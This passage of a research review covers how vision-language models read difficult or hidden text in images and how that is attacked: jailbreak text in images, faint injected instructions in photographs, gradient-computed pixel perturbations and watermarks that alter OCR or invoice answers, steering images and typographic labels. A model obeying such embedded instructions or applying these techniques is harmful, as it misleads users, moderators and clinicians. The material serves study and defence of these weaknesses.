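The first stage uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives the original image and writes an answer. The teacher receives the correct text and an altered version of the image, which may be resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed to make the text easier to read. For each token in the student's answer, the teacher calculates the probability of every possible token at that position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to get from the original image what the teacher gets from the altered one.

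The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at a task, and training favours the attempts that score best. The tasks include finding a given piece of text, reading a marked region, finding and reading all the text in an image, and answering a question about one part of an image. The first stage used 50,000 synthetic examples and the second used 70,000.

To test the trained model, they made AdvSpot, a set of 383 real images covering 13 kinds of difficult text, with a question about each text. The original model answered 29.8% of the questions correctly, rising to 46.8% after the first training stage and 57.1% after the second. When the teacher had the correct text but no altered image, the first stage reached only 34.7%, so most of that stage's gain depended on the altered view. The best model without special training was Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 47.6%.

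The gains were very uneven:

| Kind of text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Formed from symbols | 0% | 68.6% |
| Formed from lines | 2.9% | 54.3% |
| Covered by a pattern | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Mirrored | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Tiny | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |

Each row covers only 30 to 35 texts, so one answer changes a percentage by about three points. The falls in the last three rows therefore mean little, but there is no sign that training helped with tiny or faint text.

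Cao and colleagues also made 500 pairs of images with the same words in the same position, once as ordinary text and once in a difficult form. The original model read 99.4% of the ordinary versions and 25.8% of the difficult ones. Mirroring the text cut reading accuracy from 99% to 2%, but the model still marked the text's position almost perfectly, so some failures happen after a model has found the text. Blending the text into a generated picture made the model worse at both reading and locating it.

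The trained model also improved on patterns that weren't in its training data, from 7.5% to 59.3%, although these were new variants of techniques it had been trained on. On the hidden-text part of the benchmark from *Making MLLMs Blind*, its score rose only from 13.3 to 17.1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 18.4 without this training.

Peng and colleagues used a similar teacher, with a shrunken copy of each image as the extra view. Their training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the moderation images from 26.5 to 88.6, but made the model somewhat worse at ordinary reading. Its score on DocVQA, a document question-answering test, fell from 95.9 to 93.0.

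### Small print

Text that is too small needs the opposite treatment. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested whether seven recent models could read random five-character codes. They printed each code in black on a small white label and circled it in red so that the models didn't have to search for it. The capitals ranged from 4 to 128 pixels high, and the grey background from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels wide.

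On the smallest background, no model needed capitals taller than 6 pixels to read half the codes. On the largest, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 12-pixel capitals, up from 4.2 pixels on the smallest, probably because the service shrinks large images. At that size, Anthropic's high-resolution tier keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as its standard tier, so the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times smaller. The measured ratios were 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

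By this measure, models should be able to read the eight-point type on the scanned invoice, because its capitals are still about 8 pixels high after the standard tier shrinks the page. On a faint or smudged scan, the letters would have to be larger than those in these clean codes.

The models rarely claimed to have read a code that was far too small to read. They were less reliable on 601 questions about small details in large photographs. When shrinking had erased the detail, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 5 to 9% for the Claude models. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles raised the accuracy of both families by 11 to 15 percentage points.

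### Font size, blur and rotation in attacks

An instruction in an image can't work if the model can't read it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) took 1,000 harmful requests, put each in black text on a white 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. They switched off the extra safety filters around the three commercial models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained anything useful for the harmful purpose. The table gives attack success rates for some of the conditions tested.

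| Text in the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels, first result | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 20 pixels, second result | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| 20 pixels, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
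| 20 pixels, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| 20 pixels, rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| 20 pixels, rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

Success rose steeply with type size up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. Six-pixel type has capitals only about 4 pixels high, close to the limit that Vohra and Xu found in newer models. The study's two results for unaltered 20-pixel text differ by up to 5 points, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

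Moderate blur had little effect on the success rate, but heavy blur cut it sharply. Rotation roughly halved the rate for Mistral and Qwen. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3% in the researchers' figures, although they describe both Claude and GPT-4o as relatively stable under rotation. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, though at 6% it had little room to fall.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict whether an attack would succeed without running it. An embedding model turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists. For each request, they treated the lists for the text and its image as vectors, scaled both to length 1, and measured the distance *d* between them. If *θ* is the angle between the vectors, *d*² = 2 − 2 cos *θ*, so *d* is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. With the embedding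 model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel text to 1.090 for 28-pixel text.

Across the font sizes, this distance had a correlation of −0.71 to −0.93 with attack success, depending on the target and which of two embedding models was used. A correlation of −1 would mean that success fell in a straight line as distance grew. These correlations are strong, but each is calculated from 12 points, one average for each font size. They show that tiny type affects both measurements, but not that the distance can predict which of two requests in the same type is more likely to succeed.

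Most of the relationship comes from the two smallest sizes. For text of 10 pixels and above, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of +0.21 for GPT-4o, +0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen. Once the text is legible, a smaller distance doesn't consistently go with a more successful attack.

The distance also cannot show which model is vulnerable, since it depends only on the text and the image. The same images succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 75.5% against Mistral. The wording of the request matters as well. One family of attacks had the smallest average distance, 1.07, but never worked on GPT-4o as an image, while another with a distance of 1.12 worked 38.4% of the time. The distance may be a useful rough check of legibility, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will obey the text.

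### Faint instructions in photographs

Text that is harder for people to see is often harder for models to read, which is a problem for attackers who want to escape notice. Nagaraja and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by adding text to everyday photographs that instructed the model to ignore the picture and output a fixed word. They sent the photographs to GPT-4-turbo, an older model, without a user question.

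When the text was neon purple and in the middle of the picture, each of 12 wordings succeeded 73 to 100% of the time. The researchers then shrank the text for the eight most successful wordings. No attempts out of 800 worked at the smallest of five sizes, and 303 of 800 worked at the largest. The researchers treat the largest size as a threshold for reliable attacks, but only 38% of attempts worked at that size, and the rate was still rising.

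The next experiments matched the text to its background, usually making it slightly lighter so that the model could still detect it. Blending every pixel of the text with the picture beneath it succeeded in at most 10% of attempts, and matching each letter to the patch behind it succeeded in up to 25%. The most effective method used one colour for the whole instruction, based on the average colour of a large, even region such as a pavement. At 20 brightness levels above that average, it worked in 41% of attempts, or 64% when the instruction also named the objects to ignore. With no difference in brightness, the success rate for the instruction that named objects fell to 18%.

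The choice of region probably matters too. The researchers favoured large, smooth areas, especially at the top right and bottom centre, where they say attacks worked better, but they give no success rates by position.

These results don't show that GPT-4-turbo reliably read text that people would miss. Even the best method failed in more than a third of attempts, and the researchers never asked people whether they noticed the words. In their dark-background example, the text has a level of about 57 against a background of 37, a contrast of roughly 1.3 to 1. That is faint, but much stronger than the 1.01 to 1 that Tesseract could read on white, so an attentive person might well see it. A firmer answer would require testing people and models on the same images, as in DecoyBench, and asking the models to transcribe the words as well as checking whether they obey them.

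## Experiments in which small pixel changes alter what is read

Hidden text works only if software can read its letters. An adversarial perturbation doesn't need to contain any.

### How an attacker computes the change

Take the earlier example of an invoice total of 1,000 that a dishonest supplier wants the clerk's software to read as 7,000. Let *x* be the page image, *δ* the change to its pixels, *f* the model and *t* the string that the supplier wants. The supplier looks for the *δ* that minimises

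*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

*L* is the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the chosen string a higher probability. It is often the negative logarithm of that probability. The false 7 adds 6.9 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.001, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

The bound, *ε*, is the most that any pixel may change. With a bound of 8 brightness levels, a white pixel can darken from 255 to 247, a contrast ratio of about 1.07 to 1. Some researchers instead limit the total change across the image, or allow large changes inside a small patch.

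This is a *targeted* attack, because the attacker chooses the output. In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong output counts as success, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct string.

An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights and knows how it prepares images, so they can calculate the gradient, which shows how brightening each pixel slightly would change the loss. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that helps the attack, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit images and see the output.

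Small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. If brightening or darkening one pixel by one level moves the model's score for the false digit by 0.00001, an attacker who changes a million pixels by 8 levels, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 80. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 0.08. Real networks don't add up pixels this simply, but the example shows why computed changes can succeed where random noise of the same strength does almost nothing.

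### Attacks on OCR engines

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract with white-box access. They chose 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", and drew them in 16 fonts. Depending on the font, Tesseract read 79 to 97% of the altered words as their opposites.

Tesseract's newer recogniser processes a whole line at a time, so an attacker can't prepare a set of altered letters and paste them into any text. A change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", even though both replace "in" with "ex". The attacker has to compute each change for the specific line it will appear in.

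The researchers also altered a few words in longer documents. In one of Hillary Clinton's e-mails, Tesseract misread the date of a dinner, "Tuesday, May 19", as "Thursday, May 21". The researchers presented these documents as examples and gave no success rate, but they did measure the effect on programs that used the transcripts. They took film reviews that two classifiers had correctly labelled as positive or negative, and altered 250 from each of two collections. Accuracy on the transcripts fell from 100% to 5% for one classifier and to 0% for the other. Some transcripts were barely English, which would have alerted a human reader but made no difference to the classifiers.

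The smallest possible change to an image made only of black and white pixels is to flip one pixel. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports that one flip per image made Tesseract read about half of 100 four-letter words as different English words. Each image held a single word, so the result may not carry over to full lines of text.

Scattered grey specks stand out on a white page, so Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, confined the changes to what looked like a watermark, which people expect to see on documents. Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, report that a faster version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time with white-box access and used 60% less perturbation on average.

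### Attacks on models that write the transcript

A recogniser like Tesseract's estimates which character appears at each position along a line, so an error usually stays in that line. A generative model writes the whole page token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it, so one error can corrupt everything that follows. The same model may also find the text regions, choose the reading order and answer questions, so an attacker can target those tasks too. But a commercial service usually returns only text, so the attacker cannot compute the model's gradients.

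Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR, an open model that transcribes pages, using nothing but its transcripts. They needed a number that would show whether the attack was making progress, so they measured the similarity between the new transcript and the original one:

*ρ* = 2*M*/(|*a*| + |*b*|),

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two transcripts and *M* is the total length of their matching passages. Identical transcripts score 1.

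To estimate the gradient, they added a random pattern to one copy of the page, subtracted it from another, and compared the two transcripts. They did this with four patterns per step, which took eight queries, then adjusted the pixels and used one more query to check the result. Twenty steps take 180 queries, and the original transcript takes one more, for a maximum of 181 per page.

The attack failed on the nine English pages that the researchers completed. With pixel changes limited to 8 levels, no page reached the threshold of *ρ* ≤ 0.05, which requires the model to lose nearly everything on the page. A 1,500-character invoice with one wrong digit in the account number would still score above 0.99. Targeted attacks on Chinese pages did not change the transcripts. The researchers planned to report character error rates but give none in these pilot results.

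The researchers did find one large failure, on a demonstration page that they left out of the count. The transcript grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated a passage and inserted pieces of its own prompt. The similarity fell to 0.057, meaning only about 1,000 characters still matched. Since they had not yet run the comparison with random noise, it isn't clear whether their search caused the failure or whether any slight disturbance would have.

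The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers. With four random patterns, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(4/3,100,000), or 0.001, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the direction the attacker needs. The experiment shows that 181 queries were too few for this method, but it is weak evidence about how an attacker with more queries or a better search would do.

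### Changing the answer without a transcript

When an attack changes an OCR transcript, someone can find the error by comparing the transcript with the page. A model that answers questions directly from the page image may never produce a transcript to check. If an attack makes the model report the wrong total, a separate OCR engine could still read the total correctly.

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two small models of this kind, Pix2Struct and Donut. They used 1,000 invoices with five questions each, and assumed that the attacker had white-box access and knew the question. The assumption about the question is reasonable for a company that asks the same thing about every invoice. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly the answer the attacker had chosen.

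When the researchers could alter the whole page, they succeeded on one question nearly 100% of the time with Pix2Struct, changing pixels by at most 8 levels, and just under 80% of the time with Donut, changing them by at most 32. They also tried changing pixels by up to 96 levels within a square patch in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. The patch worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

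The changes to whole pages are described as imperceptible, but this was not tested with people. On white paper, a change of 32 levels can produce a contrast of 1.3 to 1, and a change of 96 levels 2.6 to 1. A person would probably notice the patch but might mistake it for a stamp or a logo.

Success fell as the attacker tried to control more answers on the same page, and for Donut it was close to zero with only two answers. The attack on a single question mostly left the other answers alone, which would make it harder to detect, though it is unclear exactly how many changed. The researchers define collateral damage as the share of other answers that are wrong, and report it as low. Yet the two models were only 51% and 41% accurate on unaltered invoices, so they must already have been giving many wrong answers. The researchers probably counted changes from each model's original answers instead.

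The chosen answers were short phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry". Pintore and colleagues argue that the method extends to any string, including a false amount, but they didn't test one. They saved each altered page as a file, which rounded its pixels to whole brightness levels, and found that the attacks still worked on a fresh, unmodified copy of the model.

### Watermarks that disrupt a whole page

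An attacker can also disrupt a model without knowing what the user will ask. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) repeated the word "confidential" diagonally across each page in semi-transparent letters that covered about 8% of its area. They then adjusted the brightness of only the pixels in those letters.

The researchers targeted the vision encoder. For each part of the page, they compared the lists of numbers that the model produced from the clean and altered versions. The attack pushes the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, towards 90 degrees. With a simple average across the page, the attack could leave small regions resembling the original, so the researchers gave those regions more weight, which raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 88% to 97%.

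The experiment tested two open models on 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. For the questions each model had answered correctly on the clean page, the table gives the share for which its answer on the altered page was wrong, irrelevant or missing. Another language model judged the answers.

| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Random changes to the strokes | 5.2% | 8.3% |
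| Computed changes to the strokes | 96.8% | 71.9% |

The random changes had about the same strength as the computed ones, so the damage doesn't come from covering up text or adding noise. In one example, a reader could see the number 26,761 on the page, but Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds".

Fifteen volunteers rated the pages. They judged all the original text readable in 98.4% of ratings for ordinary watermarks, 97.9% for watermarks computed against Qwen, and 97.6% for those computed against InternVL. The watermark was plainly visible, but the volunteers weren't asked whether it looked suspicious, which a clerk would need to notice.

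Moving the watermark from over the text to blank parts of the page cut the attack's success rate on InternVL from 64% to 22%, but the attack still succeeded 99% of the time on Qwen. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that Qwen combines information from across the page, whereas InternVL first processes separate tiles, so a mark in the margin has less influence on how it reads the text.

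They also attacked MinerU2.5, which divides a page into regions and then transcribes each one. They scored the transcripts by edit distance, where 0 means a perfect match and values near 1 mean almost nothing is right. On a benchmark of 1,651 pages, the distance rose from 0.06 with ordinary watermarks to 0.84 with computed ones.

To find out which step had failed, they combined the regions found on one version of a page with the pixels of another, using 200 pages:

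| Regions found on | Pixels transcribed from | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | Altered page | 0.85 |
| Clean page | Altered page | 0.07 |
| Altered page | Clean page | 0.84 |

The attack mainly prevented MinerU2.5 from finding the text. Given the right regions, the model could read the altered text almost perfectly, but on its own it found no regions at all on 37 of the 200 pages. This is much cruder than changing a digit, and an empty transcript is easier to notice than a plausible wrong total.

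### Images that steer an answer without words

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that a model would answer questions about them in a particular style or from a particular viewpoint. One example is a chart of a falling share price. When a user asked how the fall might affect investor confidence, the open model LLaVA answered that it could hurt confidence. When given an altered copy of the chart, LLaVA answered that the fall could be an opportunity to buy.

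The researchers didn't need to know the user's question in advance. For each of 15 images, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them in the desired way, such as with a positive tone. They used 40% of these pairs to compute one set of pixel changes that made the target model's answers resemble the examples, and tested it on the rest. No pixel value could change by more than 32 levels. This took 1 to 3.5 hours per image, depending on the model.

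They tried 12 goals on three open models and compared the altered images with a written instruction from the user. Some of the results, as the share of answers that met the goal:

| Goal | Model | Unaltered image | Written instruction | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| Republican slant | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| Answer in Spanish | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 79% | 80% |
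| Answer in Spanish | LLaVA | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Advertise an investment | InstructBLIP | 0% | 1% | 49% |
| Negative tone | LLaVA | 3% | 25% | 5% |

The altered images sometimes worked better than the written instruction, but had little success with several goals. ChatGPT rated about 96% of the answers as still relevant to the question. A user would therefore see a sensible but slanted answer, which is harder to recognise as an attack than a wrong number.

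An OCR engine finds no text in these images because they contain no letter shapes, so a filter that searches OCR output for commands would have nothing to search. A vision-language model, however, converts an image into the same form that it uses to represent words. The attack adjusts the pixels until the converted image influences the answer as an instruction would, although it need not correspond to any sentence. Researchers call such an input a *soft prompt*. It works only on models that process it in a suitable way.

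The images can't have worked by spelling out a message, because all three models failed to recognise even plain black text on a white background in the researchers' tests.

### Transfer to other models

The white-box studies assume that the attacker has the model the victim uses. A supplier who doesn't know which model a customer has might compute the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers. Han and colleagues tested this by giving watermarks computed for one model to another, without any further adjustment, on 200 pages:

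| Computed for | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Computed watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL, 2B version | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, Mistral version | LLaVA-v1.6, Vicuna version | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen, 3B version | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% |

Transfer was strong between some closely related models and weak between model families. The source and target in the first three rows have vision encoders of the same design, but the small gain for Qwen shows that a shared design doesn't guarantee strong transfer.

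Zhang and colleagues report better transfer for images that steer the tone of an answer. They computed the changes on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on four other open models. Compared with unaltered images, those meant to elicit positive answers raised the average share of positive answers from 16% to 39%, and those meant to elicit negative answers raised the average share of negative answers from 12% to 33%. However, the researchers saved ten versions of each altered image and reported the one that worked best. An attacker who can't test images on the victim's model can't pick the best version this way and should expect a lower rate.

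The images transferred poorly to GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested. Those meant to produce positive answers lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%, and those meant to produce negative answers raised the negative share from 5% to 6%. Images meant to produce neutral answers raised the neutral share from 67% to 83%, but this isn't good evidence that GPT-4o followed the hidden instruction, because a noisy picture might make a model answer more cautiously whatever the attacker intended.

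### Compression, resizing and printing

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include much of a perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their images before giving them to MiniGPT-4, the share of positive answers fell from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered images. They then computed the attack as a visible patch, and 52% of the answers were positive even after compression. An attacker can therefore get around compression by using a patch, but the patch is easier to spot.

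Resizing gave less consistent results. Han and colleagues shrank pages so that the longer side did not exceed a limit. They used 403 questions about 96 pages to test watermarks computed for the original size and others computed for several sizes at once.

| Model | Watermark | Original size | Limit of 1,920 pixels | Limit of 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 4.2% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
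| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Computed for one size | 97.6% | 25.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Computed for several sizes | 86.0% | 40.9% | 32.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Ordinary | 9.4% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Computed for one size | 72.0% | 67.4% | 48.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Computed for several sizes | 69.3% | 67.7% | 63.9% |

Shrinking the page removed most of the effect on Qwen but much less of the effect on InternVL. This may be because InternVL already shrinks large pages to fit at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. The attacker accounts for that step when computing the watermark, so a moderate reduction beforehand may change little. Qwen accepts much larger images at full size, so a watermark computed for it can depend on detail that shrinking removes.

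Printing is a harder test, because ink, paper and the scanner all alter the pixels. Song and Shmatikov found that changes large enough to survive printing and scanning usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. They did get one altered word to produce the same false reading after it was printed and scanned. Sun and colleagues excluded printing and scanning from their study.

A supplier who e-mails the invoice avoids the printer but still doesn't control every pixel the model receives. If the altered page is an image inside a PDF, the customer's software sets the resolution at which the page is drawn, and may resample the image before the model resizes it.

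## Experiments in which words in a picture override the picture

Anyone can carry out a typographic attack by writing a word on a piece of paper and holding it in front of a camera. The attack requires no hidden text or computed changes to pixels. The software reads the word correctly but gives it too much weight.

### How CLIP compares an image with labels

Much of the early research on these attacks concerned CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, rather than writing answers. Like the embedding models in the font-size experiments, it turns images and texts into vectors, using a separate encoder for each. It then picks the candidate label, such as "a photo of a clock", whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector.

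OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet, so that each image's vector would be closer to the vector of its own text than to those of other texts. Captions often repeat words in the picture, such as the name on a shopfront, so reading those words helps a model find the right match. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites an estimate that half the images in LAION-2B, a widely used training collection, contain text.

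Suppose a photograph of a clock has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "clock" and 0.18 with "taxi" (these numbers are invented). Someone then puts a note reading "taxi" beside the clock, without covering it. A single vector now has to represent both the clock and the word, so it moves towards "taxi" and slightly away from "clock". If the similarities become 0.28 for "taxi" and 0.26 for "clock", CLIP labels the image "taxi", even though the image still matches "clock" fairly well.

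*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that the model was learning to read and with proposing attacks that use written words. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and that the word "pizza" made it identify a dog as a pizza. The attack also works without words, since dollar signs on a picture of a poodle made CLIP identify it as a piggy bank.

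*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also compared the image encoder's vectors for pictures of single words. The closest words to "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", so the encoder had learned something about what written words mean as well as how they look.

### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) collected 1,162 photographs for *SCAM* to measure the effect on a larger scale. Nine contributors photographed 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it. The researchers then made two more versions of each photograph: they painted over the word to leave a blank note, and then added the same word back in a computer font.

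The experiment tested 99 models that, like CLIP, match images with text. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with handwritten notes than with blank ones, and 36 points lower with the computer font. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34% with handwriting, so it chose the word on the note about two-thirds of the time.

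The researchers conclude that computer-generated text is a good substitute for handwriting in experiments. Their data mostly support this for the matching models, although the computer font fooled them more often. When handwriting fooled a matching model, the font fooled it on the same picture about 95% of the time. For the 12 vision-language models they also tested, the figure was only 62%, even though average accuracy was similar with handwriting (72%) and the font (74%). Synthetic images therefore give a fair estimate of a vision-language model's average accuracy, but they are a poor guide to which photographs will fool it.

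Some models resisted the notes because they had learned less. The preprint, *SCAM* (2025), includes results for four models trained on unfiltered images from a collection called CommonPool:

| Images processed in training, including repeats | Model design | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | ViT-B-32 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| 128 million | ViT-B-32 | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| 1.3 billion | ViT-B-16 | 98.0% | 88.7% |
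| 13 billion | ViT-L-14 | 99.5% | 74.7% |

The first two models probably couldn't read the notes. The models with more training recognised objects better but were also easier to mislead with words. The design also changes, so the table can't isolate the effect of training.

Training images also matter. Ten models with the same ViT-B-16 design but different training sets scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. The model trained on unfiltered CommonPool images scored 89%, while one trained only on images and captions that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71%. CLIP may have given higher ratings to pictures whose captions repeated the words in them, which would have passed its weakness on to the new model.

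### Larger language models

A vision-language model can have an advantage over CLIP because it usually receives many vectors for different parts of the picture, rather than one for the whole. In principle, the language model can then tell the note from the object. Westerhoff and colleagues gave these models the same two choices, as options (a) and (b).

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
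| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder that scored 34% on its own. The LLaVA model with the largest language model reached 85% accuracy with this encoder, so the encoder must have passed on information about the object that CLIP's single comparison did not use.

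The researchers conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness, but size does not reliably predict how well a model does. The 12B Gemma model did worse than the 4B one, and Llama's 90B model did worse than LLaVA's 34B model. Developers may also have trained the larger LLaVA and Gemma models differently from the smaller ones.

Using an encoder that resists the notes better doesn't reliably make the whole model more resistant either. The researchers put such an encoder into LLaVA, keeping the language model and training the same. The new model was not clearly more resistant, and its overall performance fell. Gemma 3 uses a version of SigLIP, a type of encoder that generally resisted the notes better than CLIP, yet its two smaller models did no better than the smaller LLaVA models.

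More informative prompts can help a model use the information it has. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues used them to cut the performance lost to typographic attacks from 42.07% to 13.90%.

### Choosing a word that suits the picture

The words in SCAM were unrelated to the objects, but an attacker can choose a word that is easier to confuse with the picture. In the clock example, "taxi" starts 0.12 behind "clock". If "watch" starts only 0.03 behind, a much smaller pull from the written word is enough to change the model's answer.

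Wang and colleagues tested this idea on an open version of CLIP. They used 579 one-word labels and pictures the model had classified correctly, and wrote the chosen word in yellow at eight places on each picture. Words whose vectors were closer to the picture's vector were more likely to cause a mistake. Pictures the model had classified with high confidence were harder to attack.

They then considered an attacker who wants to get many pictures past a moderator. The same word on hundreds of pictures would look suspicious, so they let the attacker use each word only once. Giving each picture the most similar word still available raised the success rate by 21% compared with random pairing.

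CLIP and people didn't always agree on what was similar. The method labelled a dragonfly "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and a baseball "ballplayer". Both make sense, but it also labelled a pizza "sidewinder", a kind of snake. The attack worked in all three cases, so a moderator who looked only for plausible wrong labels would miss some attacks.

The words chosen with CLIP also worked on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model with a similar encoder. The researchers wrote one word in black on white space at the top of each picture and asked the model to choose between the true label and the written one. Random words reduced its accuracy by 13 percentage points, from 62% to 49%, and similar words reduced it by 24 points, from 63% to 39%. The researchers report attack success rates of 51% and 61%, but these include the 37 to 38% of pictures that the model got wrong without added text.

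### False reports on brain scans

In medicine, a model that follows the text instead of the picture could report a tumour that isn't there. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) gave ten vision-language models 600 brain MRI studies and asked whether each study showed a tumour. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis, so the results don't show how a system approved for hospital use would perform.

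The researchers tested clean images, images with a visible radiology report, and images with text that human reviewers could not see but OCR could read. They also tested a defence they call immune prompting, which adds protective instructions in several stages. They analysed 27,000 calls, but ten models, 600 studies and the five conditions they list would make 30,000, so some combinations must be missing.

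*Sensitivity* is the share of scans with a tumour that a model correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of scans without one that it correctly clears. On clean images, before any attack, the median sensitivity was 0.79, the median specificity 0.59 and the median accuracy 0.69. A typical model therefore missed about a fifth of the tumours and gave a false alarm on about 41% of the tumour-free scans.

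| Condition | Median specificity | Median false-positive rate | Median attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.59 | 0.41 | – |
| Visible report | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Text that people could not see | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Text that people could not see, with defensive prompt | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With the visible report, all ten models reported a tumour on every tumour-free scan. Sensitivity alone could hide this failure, because a model that reports a tumour on every scan has perfect sensitivity.

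The hidden text reduced the median accuracy across the ten models from 0.69 to 0.43. The defensive prompt raised it to 0.56, recovering half the loss, and also recovered about 40% of the lost median specificity. Three models still gave a false alarm on every tumour-free scan. Individual models may have recovered more or less than the medians suggest.

The results on clean images were also weak, and a model that can barely tell a tumour from healthy tissue has little visual evidence to counter a written report. A model that reads scans well might resist the text better, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

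### Instructions on cancer images and captions on surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction rather than a false report. This prompt injection told the model to describe the organ but say it looked healthy, so the model can fail by obeying the instruction even if it recognises the cancer.

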